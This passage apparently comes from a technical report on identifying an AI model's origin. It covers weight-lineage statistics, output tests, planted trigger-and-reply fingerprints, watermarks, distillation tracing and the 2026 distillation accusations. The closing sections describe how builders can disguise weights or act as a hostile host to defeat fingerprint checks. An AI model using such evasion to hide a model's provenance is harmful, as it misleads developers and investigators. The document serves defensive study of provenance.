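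The tester can also combine the p-values from different layers using Fisher's method. Because each layer can be shuffled separately, these p-values are independent if the models are unrelated. The tester compares −2 Σ ln p with the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per layer. If a model had 32 layers and each gave a p-value of 0.1, which is weak evidence on its own, the combined p-value would be less than one in 50 million.

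### The Llama family and the Miqu leak

Zhu and colleagues tried these tests on 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture. Six were base models that different groups had trained from scratch, and the rest were derivatives. According to public documentation, 69 of the 210 possible pairs were related, and the tests identified all 69. The version with 99 shuffled copies gave each related pair a p-value of 0.01, the lowest it can produce. The rank-correlation version gave each one a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number the software could store at full precision. The p-values for unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected. For example, the rank-correlation version gave 0.60 for Llama 2 and the original Llama, which Meta trained separately.

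The hardest case was probably Llemma, a mathematics model built from Code Llama, which Meta had built from Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues calculated that these two steps added 750 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training, equal to 37.5% of the text Meta used for Llama 2. This extra training did not noticeably weaken the match.

The models' behaviour was a much poorer guide. Code Llama's next-word predictions differed more from Llama 2's than those of two unrelated models did. Simple distances between weights can also mislead. Earlier researchers found that some derivatives were farther from their parent than unrelated models were. Zhu and colleagues used the same kind of distance successfully, perhaps because the shuffled copies show what distance is normal for each pair.

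They also tested Miqu, a 70-billion-parameter model whose origin had been a matter of speculation. An account named miqudev uploaded it to Hugging Face in 2024, and Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was a leaked Mistral model. Comparing Miqu with Llama 2-70B gave a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, so Mistral had built it from Meta's model. Two other models of the same architecture gave p-values of 0.57 and 0.54 against Llama 2-70B. The weights linked Miqu to Llama 2, but the link to Mistral came from Mensch's statement, and neither the weights nor the statement revealed who was behind the account.

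### Different architectures and partial copies

Many derivatives have a different architecture from their parent. A developer may prune a model, removing layers or units to make it smaller, so the remaining units no longer have the same numbers as in the parent. Zhu and colleagues designed a more flexible test for such cases. It compares how units respond to sample text.

The program pairs the units of the two models twice, once by their responses through matrix G and once by their responses through matrix U. It then checks whether the two pairings agree. In related models they do, even if someone has reordered the units, because the layer only works if G and U list the units in the same order. In unrelated models, each pairing is essentially random, so the two don't agree. If one model has fewer units, the program fills the gap with zeros.

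Because of this flexibility, the test's output is no longer mathematically guaranteed to be a p-value, though it looks like one. Zhu and colleagues checked it on the 141 unrelated pairs among their 21 models and found results spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as genuine p-values would be. Every related pair again scored below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸.

The researchers also tried to provoke a false match by training two 7-billion-parameter models with the same architecture, method and data, but different random starts and a different order of data. They compared the models at four points during training, and the flexible test gave p-values of 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.027. A tester using the common 5% cut-off would have wrongly flagged the last comparison as a match. One low value in a series of tests is not alarming, but it is a good reason to use a stricter cut-off here. The related pairs scored so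 much lower that a far stricter cut-off would still detect them.

The flexible test can also show which parts of a model came from another. Meta has said it made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B. Zhu and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and identified which of the larger model's 32 layers probably became the smaller model's 28. In the first layer, the remaining units appeared to come from throughout the original layer rather than from one block.

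Partial copying can make it hard to give a yes-or-no answer about whether two models are related. StripedHyena-Nous-7B is a hybrid model built partly from pieces of Mistral-7B. When Zhu and colleagues compared the two models' first layers with the rank-correlation test, one attention matrix gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁹, while the G and U matrices gave 0.52 and 0.72. Someone who tested only the G and U matrices would have concluded that the models were unrelated.

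### Products, alignments and layer statistics

Other researchers compute a similarity score and treat models above some cut-off as related. Several of these methods look at the attention part of each layer, which determines which earlier words the model draws on. The calculation uses a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K, but the result depends only on their product, W_Q W_Kᵀ. (The raised T means that rows and columns change places.) With single numbers instead of matrices, a query weight of 6 and a key weight of 2 have the same product as 12 and 1. In the same way, anyone can multiply W_Q by an invertible matrix C and make the opposite change to W_K:

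(W_Q C)(W_K C⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q C C⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

Both matrices now look different, and the model behaves as before.

HuRef, a method from 2024, therefore compares products of matrices rather than the separate matrices. To also cancel out any reordering of the model's internal dimensions, it computes X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ, where X contains the model's embeddings for a chosen set of tokens. It uses similar products from the rest of the attention calculation and from the feed-forward part of the layer. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how HuRef can then turn the result into a picture that people can compare by eye.

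Heavy fine-tuning lowers HuRef's similarity scores, where 1 means identical. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) lists the scores for several derivatives of Llama 2. A finance model fine-tuned on 5 million tokens scored 0.995, but Code Llama scored 0.255 and Llemma 0.226.

AWM, from 2025, first works out which parts of the two models correspond. Liu and colleagues explain that it lines up blocks such as the query and key matrices and then measures their similarity. The measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, for which He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, give the formula

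CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are the two matrices with each column's average subtracted, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is 1 when the rows of X relate to one another in the same pattern as the rows of Y, and close to 0 when the patterns are unrelated.

A much simpler method uses layer-by-layer statistics. For every layer of each model, the tester calculates the standard deviation (the spread around the average) of the numbers in an attention matrix. The tester then calculates the correlation between the two models' lists of standard deviations. Evidence of this kind was central to the Pangu dispute.

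*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) scores AWM, HuRef, layer statistics and its own method, Trace, on the same pairs of models. The table gives five of those pairs.

| Pair | Relationship | AWM | HuRef | Layer statistics | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B and its Instruct version | Shared base | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B | Same series | 0.667 | n/a | 0.986 | 0.868 |
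| Llama 2-7B and Llama 2-13B | Same series | 0.012 | n/a | 0.984 | 0.451 |
| Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B | Independent | 0.006 | −0.019 | 0.952 | 0.622 |
| Llama 2-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B | Independent | 0.008 | 0.385 | 0.956 | 0.360 |

All four methods give derivatives a score close to 1. AWM leaves the widest gap between related and unrelated pairs, with all 27 independent pairs scoring 0.01 or lower and all 20 pairs with a shared base scoring 0.99 or higher. Layer statistics leave very little room for error, since two unrelated pairs in the table have correlations above 0.95. HuRef's score of 0.385 for Llama 2 and DeepSeek's model is higher than the scores Zhang and colleagues list for Code Llama and Llemma. These numbers come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough, but if they are right, no single cut-off would catch those two derivatives without also flagging DeepSeek's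 model.

A similarity score also doesn't provide an error rate. Someone has to measure how often unrelated models score above the cut-off, and 27 pairs are too few to show that false matches are rare. Zhu and colleagues' exact p-values don't depend on such a sample.

### Singular values

A matrix turns one list of numbers into another, and in doing so stretches some directions more than others. Its singular values are the amounts of stretching, from largest to smallest. Reordering the rows or columns doesn't change them. Small changes to the weights can't change them much either, because of a rule known as Weyl's inequality:

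|σᵢ(W + Δ) − σᵢ(W)| ≤ ‖Δ‖₂

Here σᵢ is the i-th singular value, Δ is the change that fine-tuning makes to the matrix W, and ‖Δ‖₂ is the largest singular value of Δ. If fine-tuning changes a matrix only slightly, every singular value stays close to its original value.

Zhang and colleagues build a fingerprint from the singular values of W_Q W_Kᵀ and the eigenvalues of W_Qᵀ W_K. Eigenvalues are related quantities that stay the same when someone disguises the weights with a matrix C as above. The method takes the 256 largest of each from the first eight layers, scales them, and adds up the differences between two models. It counts models as related if their distance is below 24. Llemma's distance from Llama 2 was 12.7, so the method handled heavy fine-tuning much better than HuRef did. Unrelated models were at least 34 away from the two targets, Llama 2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, but a heavily pruned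 version of Llama 2 was only just below the cut-off, at 23.3. The researchers chose the cut-off partly from the gap between related and unrelated models in their own trial, so it may work less well on models they didn't try.

He and colleagues summarise each layer with a single number. They divide the largest singular values of matrix G by their total to get shares pᵢ, and calculate exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), which is roughly the number of directions that matter. Four equal singular values give 4, and if one is much larger than the rest, the result is close to 1. They then average these numbers within eight groups of layers and compare the eight averages from each model. Related pairs scored at least 0.97, pairs in which one model had been pruned, quantized or similarly changed scored at least 0.91, and unrelated pairs scored at most 0.23. The gap is wide, but this trial had only 14 unrelated pairs.

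All trained models of a given type share some structure, whether or not they have a common origin. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) remove one such shared pattern before comparing what remains. In a small case study of ten public models with the Llama 2 architecture, their method correctly identified three as related to the reference model and seven as unrelated.

### Resemblance within a series

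Trace also relies on singular values, but Chen and colleagues wanted it to recognise relationships looser than shared weights. They distinguish three degrees of relatedness. Independent models come from different developers or training pipelines. Models in the same series share a design and training method but differ in size, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. Models with a shared base descend from the same trained weights.

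For each matrix W in a layer, Trace calculates

t(W) = √tr(WᵀW) = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²)

Here, tr is the trace, the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The result equals the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so it measures their overall size. A matrix with singular values 3 and 4 gives 5. For each model, the program lists this result for each layer, from first to last. If one model has fewer layers, the program stretches the shorter list to match. It then calculates the correlation between the two lists, repeats this for seven kinds of matrix, and averages the correlations.

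The paper reports experiments on 57 pairs of actual models, which the researchers expanded to more than 110 pairs by adding random noise to the weights. Independent pairs averaged 0.311 and same-series pairs 0.650. Models from one series therefore resemble each other even when they don't share weights, presumably because the developer used a similar recipe. Four pairings of Qwen2.5 with the later Qwen3 averaged 0.479, between the independent and same-series averages. Every pair with a shared base scored at least 0.997, well above the highest same-series score of 0.930.

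This is the closest any of these methods comes to recognising a developer's style, which would be useful if a company released a new model under a false name. But it isn't reliable enough to support an accusation. A randomly chosen same-series pair has a higher Trace score than a randomly chosen independent pair about 85% of the time. In the table above, Meta's Llama 3.1-8B is closer to Mistral's model (0.622) than Meta's two Llama 2 models are to each other (0.451).

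The measure is also fragile for same-series models. Chen and colleagues chose noise they considered too weak to impair the models, but it reduced the score for two sizes of Google's Gemma from 0.617 to 0.029. Scores for two of the other nine same-series pairs also fell sharply, while scores for models with a shared base barely changed. The Mistral pair may not belong in the same-series group. Its AWM score of 0.667 is far above the group's next highest, 0.084, which suggests that Mixtral inherited some of Mistral-7B's weights.

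Trace can't distinguish a lightly fine-tuned model from a heavily fine-tuned one, since both score almost 1. To tell them apart, Chen and colleagues compare the directions that each matrix stretches most, as well as the amounts. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B on increasing shares of one dataset, from 10% to 100%, this score fell steadily from 0.976 to 0.889. Quantization also lowers the score. Storing Qwen2.5-7B at 4-bit precision reduced it to 0.357, whereas Alibaba's own fine-tuning of the same model into a chat assistant only reduced it to 0.823. The investigator in the bank fraud therefore couldn't use the score to determine whether whoever quantized the model had changed anything besides the precision.

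### What a match leaves open

A lineage test could probably still link the quantized file in that case to the company's base model, because quantization hardly affected the main lineage scores in the trials by Zhang and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. The investigator would need the weights of both the suspect model and the right reference model. If the true parent is private, the investigator may find no match even after checking every public model.

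A match shows that two models share an origin, but not necessarily that either came from the other. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't distinguish a parent and its derivative from two derivatives of the same parent. At most 15 of their 69 related pairs can consist of a model and its immediate parent, because they tested six base models and only 15 derivatives. If two start-ups each fine-tuned Llama 2 and one accused the other of theft, the test would return a minuscule p-value even if neither had seen the other's work. Before treating a match as evidence of copying, an investigator should check whether both models match an older public one. The p-value can't establish the order of events, but release dates and training records may help to do so.

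A distilled model doesn't inherit the weights of the model it learned from, so their weights don't match. Some papers nevertheless report that their fingerprints survive distillation. Zhang and colleagues, He and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1 model, and found that it matched a Qwen model. *TokenPrint* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's distilled models started from published base models, in this case one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The fingerprints correctly traced the weights to Alibaba but did not show that the answers came from DeepSeek.

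## Identifying a model from its output

Cursor's customers never received the weights of Composer 2, and the victims of the bank fraud saw only messages. In cases like these, a tester can examine only the model's output. Some testers can choose what to ask the model, and some services also report the probability the model assigned to each word. A tester who has only published text, such as the posts of a suspicious account, has much less evidence.

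### Comparing answers and style

The simplest approach is to ask two models the same questions and count how often their answers agree. But models trained on similar data tend to give similar answers, even when neither was made from the other. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) tried a published test of this kind on Pythia, a family of models whose training data is public. Two Pythia models trained separately on nearly the same text had a similarity of 0.80, while one of them had a similarity of only 0.77 with its own fine-tuned derivative. The test would have falsely matched the two unrelated models with a p-value of about 10⁻⁵.

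A style classifier is a program that learns each model's habits of wording from examples. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Tong and Chen, 2026) describes one method that trains a classifier on text from known models and another that uses questions chosen to bring out differences in style. The investigator needs plenty of text from every candidate model. An ordinary classifier will pick one of the candidates even if the true source isn't among them, so style is better for suggesting a source than for proving it.

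### A test based on training order

Kuditipudi and colleagues propose testing whether one model derives from another by looking for traces of the order of the original model's training data, rather than by measuring how alike the two models are. A language model learns from its training examples in sequence, and each new example slightly overwrites what it learned from earlier ones. When training ends, the model and its derivatives therefore retain late examples slightly better than early ones. Developers usually shuffle their training data, so the order is random, and a model from an unrelated training run should not perform better on the late examples.

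Suppose a developer, Alice, suspects that Bob's chat service runs on a derivative of her model. The test has five steps:

1. Alice draws a random sample of n examples from her training data and notes when her model saw each one.
2. She obtains the probability that Bob's model gives to the text of each example. A model gives a higher probability to text it remembers.
3. She divides this by the probability from a reference model that she knows is unrelated to hers. Some sentences are easy for any model to predict, and the division removes much of that variation.
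4. She ranks the examples by the result and by their place in training, and calculates Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings.
5. She converts the correlation into a p-value.

The correlation is

ρ = Spearman(log[μ_B(xᵢ) / μ₀(xᵢ)], sᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an example, sᵢ is its place in the training order, and μ_B and μ₀ are the probabilities from Bob's model and the reference model. Alice converts ρ into t and then into a p-value as in the rank-correlation test on weights, with n examples in place of h hidden units.

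A correlation of 0.02 is too weak to see on a graph. With 100 examples it gives t = 0.2 and a p-value of about 0.42, which is no evidence, but with 100,000 it gives t = 6.33 and a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰. Kuditipudi and colleagues typically found correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs large samples.

The p-value is valid whatever the training data contains. If a rival trained a model on the same text in a different random order, the test would be no more likely to flag it than to flag any other unrelated model.

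Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, another family with public training data. The base models had 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. They reported p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases, although their detailed results show seven exceptions. In the three clearest failures, p-values ranged from 0.03 to 0.64. Fine-tuning had made these three models much worse at predicting ordinary text, so whoever made them would have escaped detection by damaging the model. Unrelated models, including Meta's Llama 3, all gave p-values above 0.1.

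The test also exposed an error in the documentation for one Pythia model. The documentation says the model was trained on a version of the dataset with duplicates removed, but the test found no sign of that version's training order (p = 0.91) and a very strong match with the order of the original dataset (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰). Researchers often use this model to study how training works, and they had apparently been relying on the wrong description of its data.

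The p-value depends heavily on the choice of reference model. For one Pythia model, a sample of 20 million tokens gave a p-value of 0.21 with no reference model, 0.008 with Llama 3, and about 10⁻¹⁹ with a sibling trained on almost the same data in a different order. A smaller sibling also worked, which helps because few developers would train a second full-sized model just to have a reference.

Many services return words without their probabilities. In that case, Alice can give Bob's model the beginning of each training example and record whether its next word matches the original. With one attempt at each of 3 million examples, this test gave a p-value of 0.00016 for an OLMo model. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that a test on 64 million tokens would cost about $179 at OpenAI's May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini.

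A bigger obstacle is that the tester must have the training data and know its order. Most developers publish neither, so usually only the developer can run the test, and everyone else has to trust the result. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing part of the order, such as the sequence in which the model saw Wikipedia articles. An outsider would also want proof that the developer hadn't invented the order after seeing the suspect model's answers. The developer could provide that proof by publishing a hash of the order when it releases the model.

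### When only text survives

If Alice can't query Bob's model, she can search his published text for short sequences of words that also occur in her training data. If he used her model, more of the matches should come from data used late in training. This requires no new training, but it takes a lot of text. Kuditipudi and colleagues say it needs several hundred thousand tokens, which seems optimistic, since the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens from an unmodified Pythia model. It fell to 0.025 with 1.28 million tokens and to 0.0003 with 19.2 million. They conclude that the method can't identify the author of short social media posts, though it might help estimate how much of a platform's text came from a particular model.

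Alternatively, Alice can take a copy of her model saved late in training and finish training it several times, reshuffling the remaining data each time. The retrained models learn from the same data as the original, but see the last part in a different order. If Bob's text came from the original model, that model should usually assign it a higher probability than the retrained ones do.

This method can work with a few hundred tokens, but most of the evidence comes from tiny models with about 3 million parameters, trained on simple stories. For these, repeating the last 2% of training was enough to get p-values below 0.001 from 320 tokens. For a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but the p-value was above 0.06 in a quarter of the trials. That experiment used only two retrained models, which made the results erratic. Fine-tuning also weakens the signal.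 In the tiny models, the test lost power after fine-tuning on 1% as many documents as were used in the original training.

In the bank fraud, an investigator who had only the messages would therefore need help from the company that made the base model. The company would have to retrain part of that model, and the customer-service fine-tuning might still have hidden the signal.

### Planted fingerprints

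A developer can make a model easier to recognise by training a fingerprint into it before release. In one common kind, the developer fine-tunes the model to give a secret, fixed reply to a secret string of characters that nobody would type by chance, and to behave normally otherwise. To test a suspect service, the developer sends it the string and checks for the reply. Instructional Fingerprinting, a method from 2024, uses eight such strings and treats one correct reply as a match (Sun, Chen and colleagues, *The Shape of Ownership*, 2026).

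The developer has to plant the fingerprint before anyone copies the model, keep it secret, and be able to query the suspect model. Giving every copy its own fingerprint can also be expensive, because existing methods need a separate training run for each one. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that licenses one model to hundreds of customers and wants to know which of them leaked it. It proposes a program that turns a written description of the question and answer directly into changes to the weights. The secret answer could be a customer's ID, in which case a match would point to that customer as well as to the base model.

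Sun and colleagues object that fixed questions and answers are brittle, since a question can stop working when it is reworded. Strange questions can also reveal that someone is running a test. The researchers instead train the model to structure its conclusions in certain ways when it answers questions on one subject. In mathematics, for example, the last sentence might relate the calculation to its result in one of several private patterns, in words that suit the question.

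To verify the fingerprint, the developer asks M ordinary questions on the subject and counts the conclusions that fit a pattern. The threshold is

τ = Mp₀ + √((M/2) ln(1/α))

Here p₀ is an upper estimate of how often an unmarked model's conclusions fit by chance, and α is the acceptable risk of a false match. With 100 questions, a chance rate of 2.95% and a risk of one in a thousand, the formula gives a threshold of 21.5, which Sun and colleagues round up to 22. Marked models exceeded the threshold in all 57 combinations of model and test condition, and no unmarked model did. The test conditions included quantization, pruning and fine-tuning.

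A tester who has only text can look for a statistical pattern, often called a watermark. A secret key divides the model's vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and in many schemes the division changes with the preceding words. The model generates green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. Readers are unlikely to notice, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens and calculate whether there are more than chance would explain.

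The company behind a closed model can add this bias as the model writes. People who download an open-weight model control that step and can leave the bias out, so the developer has to train it into the weights. Te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) did this in *WoE Wrote It?* with models that send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, known as experts. They trained three secretly chosen experts to prefer green tokens. To test a passage, they run it through their own copy of the model, find where those experts would have been active, and count the green tokens that follow.

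Across eight models, the method detected an average of 92.5% of marked passages from 300 tokens of text, with a threshold meant to give 1% false matches. At 100 tokens it detected about half. The models' average score on standard tests fell by 0.4 percentage points. Paraphrasing cut detection to 35% for one model and 57% for another.

The false-match rate depends on which non-matching text researchers use to set the threshold. When te Lintelo and colleagues used only writing from the unmarked version of one model, the test wrongly flagged 4.7% of human text. They therefore set the threshold with four kinds of text, including human writing and the output of a harmlessly fine-tuned version of the same model. On new text of these kinds, the average false-match rate stayed close to 1%.

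### Tracing a distilled model

Comparing weights can't identify the teacher of a distilled model, or student, because the student doesn't inherit the teacher's weights. A secret question is unlikely to help either, because the teacher gives the secret answer only when asked that question, so the student probably never saw the answer in training.

A watermark can pass to the student because the teacher's answers consistently contain extra green tokens in certain contexts. The student learns by predicting the next token of each answer, and it predicts better if it assigns green tokens a higher probability in those contexts. It therefore acquires a weaker form of the same bias, even if its builder doesn't know about the watermark.

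To look for this preference, the teacher's developer gives the student n openings of text and measures g, the average probability that it continues with a green token. If the student's service returns only words, the developer counts how often the next token is green. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, calculate a cautious p-value:

p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

Here γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. If γ is 0.5 and the developer tries 10,000 openings, a g of 0.52 gives a p-value of 0.0003, but a g of 0.51 gives 0.14.

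The watermark has to be strong enough for the student to learn, and a strong watermark makes the teacher's answers worse. The standard method favours every green token equally, including those that make no sense in context. Xu and colleagues use a second model, the proxy, to estimate which tokens a student would learn most readily. They adjust the teacher's preference for each token in proportion to

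Δ = q(G − L)

In this formula, q is the probability the proxy gives to the token, G is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one, and L is the total probability the proxy gives to green tokens. If L is 0.5, a green token with a probability of 0.4 has a Δ of 0.2. A green token with a probability of 0.001 has a Δ of only 0.0005, so the teacher is hardly more likely to choose it.

Xu and colleagues trained 100 student models on marked answers to school mathematics problems and 100 on unmarked answers. In the most realistic version of the test, the developer saw only the student's text, didn't have its training data, and used a proxy that differed from the student's base model. The new method detected 55% of the marked students with no false matches, compared with 24% for the standard method. Because the test included only 100 unmarked students, the true false-match rate could still be as high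 as about 3%.

At this strength the teacher solved only 67% of the problems, compared with about 80% with a weaker mark. A company is unlikely to accept such a drop for its ordinary customers, and Xu and colleagues expect companies to mark only the answers they send to suspicious accounts. A student might then learn from a mixture of marked and unmarked answers, and in the researchers' trials detection weakened as the share of marked answers fell.

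te Lintelo and colleagues also tested distillation. They had a marked model continue 40,000 short extracts from web pages and trained Meta's Llama 3-8B on the results. Their test flagged 79.2% of the student's passages with one teacher and 81.1% with another. For control students, which had learned from unmarked teachers, it flagged 1.4% and 1.3%.

These rates are percentages of passages, not models, so they can't be compared directly with the 55% that Xu and colleagues report. With 100 passages from a single model, a tester would flag about 80 if the model were a student and one or two if it were a control, which is enough to identify a student with near certainty. The conditions were favourable, however, because all the text that te Lintelo and colleagues collected for the student came from the marked teacher. A real builder might mix in text from many sources. Sun and colleagues' approach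 may cope better with mixtures, since a student exceeded their threshold when only 5% of its distillation data came from the marked subject.

Detecting distillation without a planted mark is harder. Huang and colleagues propose a test for models that handle both images and text. It checks whether the suspected teacher assigns higher probability to the student's answers than unrelated reference models do, which helps rule out answers that would be probable under any good model. Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, start from the student's weights and a list of possible teachers, and choose the teacher whose outputs fit best. They tested this on image classifiers and image generators, not language models. As with a style classifier, the best fit may be wrong because the real teacher may not be on the list.

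### The evidence in the 2026 accusations

In 2026, American companies and government agencies accused several Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission. Most of the evidence they described concerned who had queried those models.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had used proxy services, which resell access from large pools of accounts. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

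| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Evidence that Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

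DeepSeek is probably the best known of the three, but it accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. Anthropic said some requests asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a completed answer, which would be useful for training another model. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

If Anthropic's account is accurate, this is good evidence of who was using Claude. Payment details and metadata can lead to named people, which a fingerprint in a model usually can't. But this evidence covers only what Claude sent out, not what a company then used for training. Anthropic reported no test of the accused companies' models. It published totals and conclusions rather than the underlying records, so outsiders can't check its claims. It also competes with these companies and used the same statement to argue for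 restricting exports of advanced chips.

Anthropic acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate technique that AI companies routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. It complained that the three companies had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, none of the three had replied publicly when the article appeared.

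Other accusations relied on observed traffic. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. OpenAI made its own accusations against Chinese companies in early 2026, as Axios noted in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

In an April memo, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The Chinese embassy in Washington called this "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. The embassy also said that China "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. In these general denials, the embassy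 didn't address the account records.

On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA released a joint advisory on distillation attacks. It named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. The agencies said the six had obtained billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory lists the models each company targeted and describes how they disguised their requests.

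In a passage that CyberScoop quotes, the agencies went further than Anthropic and wrote that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. Counts of requests and tokens can't establish this on their own, because it is a claim about how the companies built their models. A watermark in the American models' answers could provide more direct evidence. Moonshot, for instance, has published the weights of Kimi K2.5, so anyone with the watermark's key could test that model for it. Anthropic's February statement doesn't mention planting a watermark. It does mention "behavioral fingerprinting", but this looks for suspicious patterns in customers' requests, not for traces of Claude in other companies' models.

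## Evasion, false matches and false accusations

In most of the trials described so far, researchers checked whether a test could identify a model they already knew to be a derivative, and nobody had a reason to cheat. In a real dispute, the builder may have altered the model to hide its origin, or the accuser may have fabricated the evidence. Even if everyone is honest, a test that rarely makes mistakes can wrongly flag many models when someone runs it across a whole model hub.

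### Ordinary wear and deliberate disguise

Builders fine-tune, quantize, prune and merge models to make them more useful or cheaper to run. Any damage this does to a fingerprint is accidental, and tests on weights generally still work afterwards. Zhang (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, compared Llama 3.1-8B with the version that Meta had fine-tuned to follow instructions, and got a p-value of about 10 to the power of −3.6 million. Meta made Llama 3.2-1B by pruning the same model and training it further. Pruning greatly weakened the evidence, and the feed-forward layers no longer matched significantly, but the p-value was still 10⁻⁶⁹¹⁸. Chen and colleagues found that Trace also detected shared ancestry after merging.

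A builder who wants to hide a model's origin can change the weights in ways that leave its answers the same, for example by reordering hidden units or rescaling matrices so that the changes cancel out. Some newer tests measure only properties that such changes can't affect. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, describe each weight matrix by the shape of its spectrum. They square the matrix's n singular values, sort the results from smallest to largest as λ₁ to λₙ, and calculate

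α = 1 + k / Σᵢ ln(λₙ₋ᵢ₊₁ / λₙ₋ₖ)

The sum runs over the k largest values, where k is half of n. Values of 1, 2, 4 and 8 give an α of about 1.96. Doubling every weight changes the values to 4, 8, 16 and 32, but their ratios stay the same, and so does α. Reordering the rows or columns doesn't change α either. In experiments with up to 499 models, the researchers report that this measure stayed stable under such disguises and under added noise, while measures that depend on the size of the weights got worse.

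*FNF* (2026) applied reordering and then rescaling to four models, including Qwen2.5-7B and a chat version of Llama 2-7B, and still identified their origins. The table lists what five other tests on weights have withstood.

| Test | Ordinary wear | Deliberate disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues' flexible test | Heavy further training, pruning | Reordered units |
| *SELF* | Fine-tuning, pruning, quantization | Matrices altered so that the changes cancel out |
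| Trace | Fine-tuning, pruning, quantization, merging | – |
| *Matrix-Driven Instant Review* | Heavy further training, pruning, conversion to a mixture of experts | Reordering and rescaling |
| *Spectral Signatures* | Fine-tuning | Reordering, rescaling, random noise |

The researchers chose these disguises themselves and often designed the test to ignore them. An opponent who studies a test can look for a change that its designers didn't consider. Zhang says some kinds of further training might defeat the method, although none did in the experiments.

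Tests on output are easier to evade, because the suspect usually runs the model and controls every answer the tester sees. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten output-based schemes against a simulated hostile host. Between 94% and 100% of fingerprint checks failed for nine of the schemes, and 65% failed for the tenth. A later scheme by Sun and colleagues still recognised its marked models after quantization, pruning and fine-tuning, but surviving these ordinary changes doesn't imply that it would withstand a hostile host. Paraphrasing the output also made the watermark that te Lintelo and colleagues trained into models much harder to detect.

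A negative result is therefore weak evidence that two models are unrelated if the suspect had a chance to interfere. Such interference doesn't weaken a positive result, because hiding one model's fingerprint doesn't make unrelated models match.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose a platform screens 2,000,000 models for derivatives of one base model, and 1,000 of them are derivatives. Its test detects 99% of derivatives and wrongly flags 0.1% of unrelated models.

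| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 derivatives | 990 | 10 |
| 1,999,000 unrelated models | 1,999 | 1,997,001 |

The test flags 2,989 models, of which 990 are derivatives, so a flag is right about one time in three. The false-match rate is low, but there are 1,999 unrelated models for every derivative. In general, the chance that a flag is right is

sd / (sd + (1 − s)f)

Here s is the share of models that are derivatives, d is the detection rate and f is the false-match rate. If an investigator tests only models already suspected on other evidence, and half of them are derivatives, the same test is right 99.9% of the time. The evidence behind the suspicion therefore matters as much as the test result.

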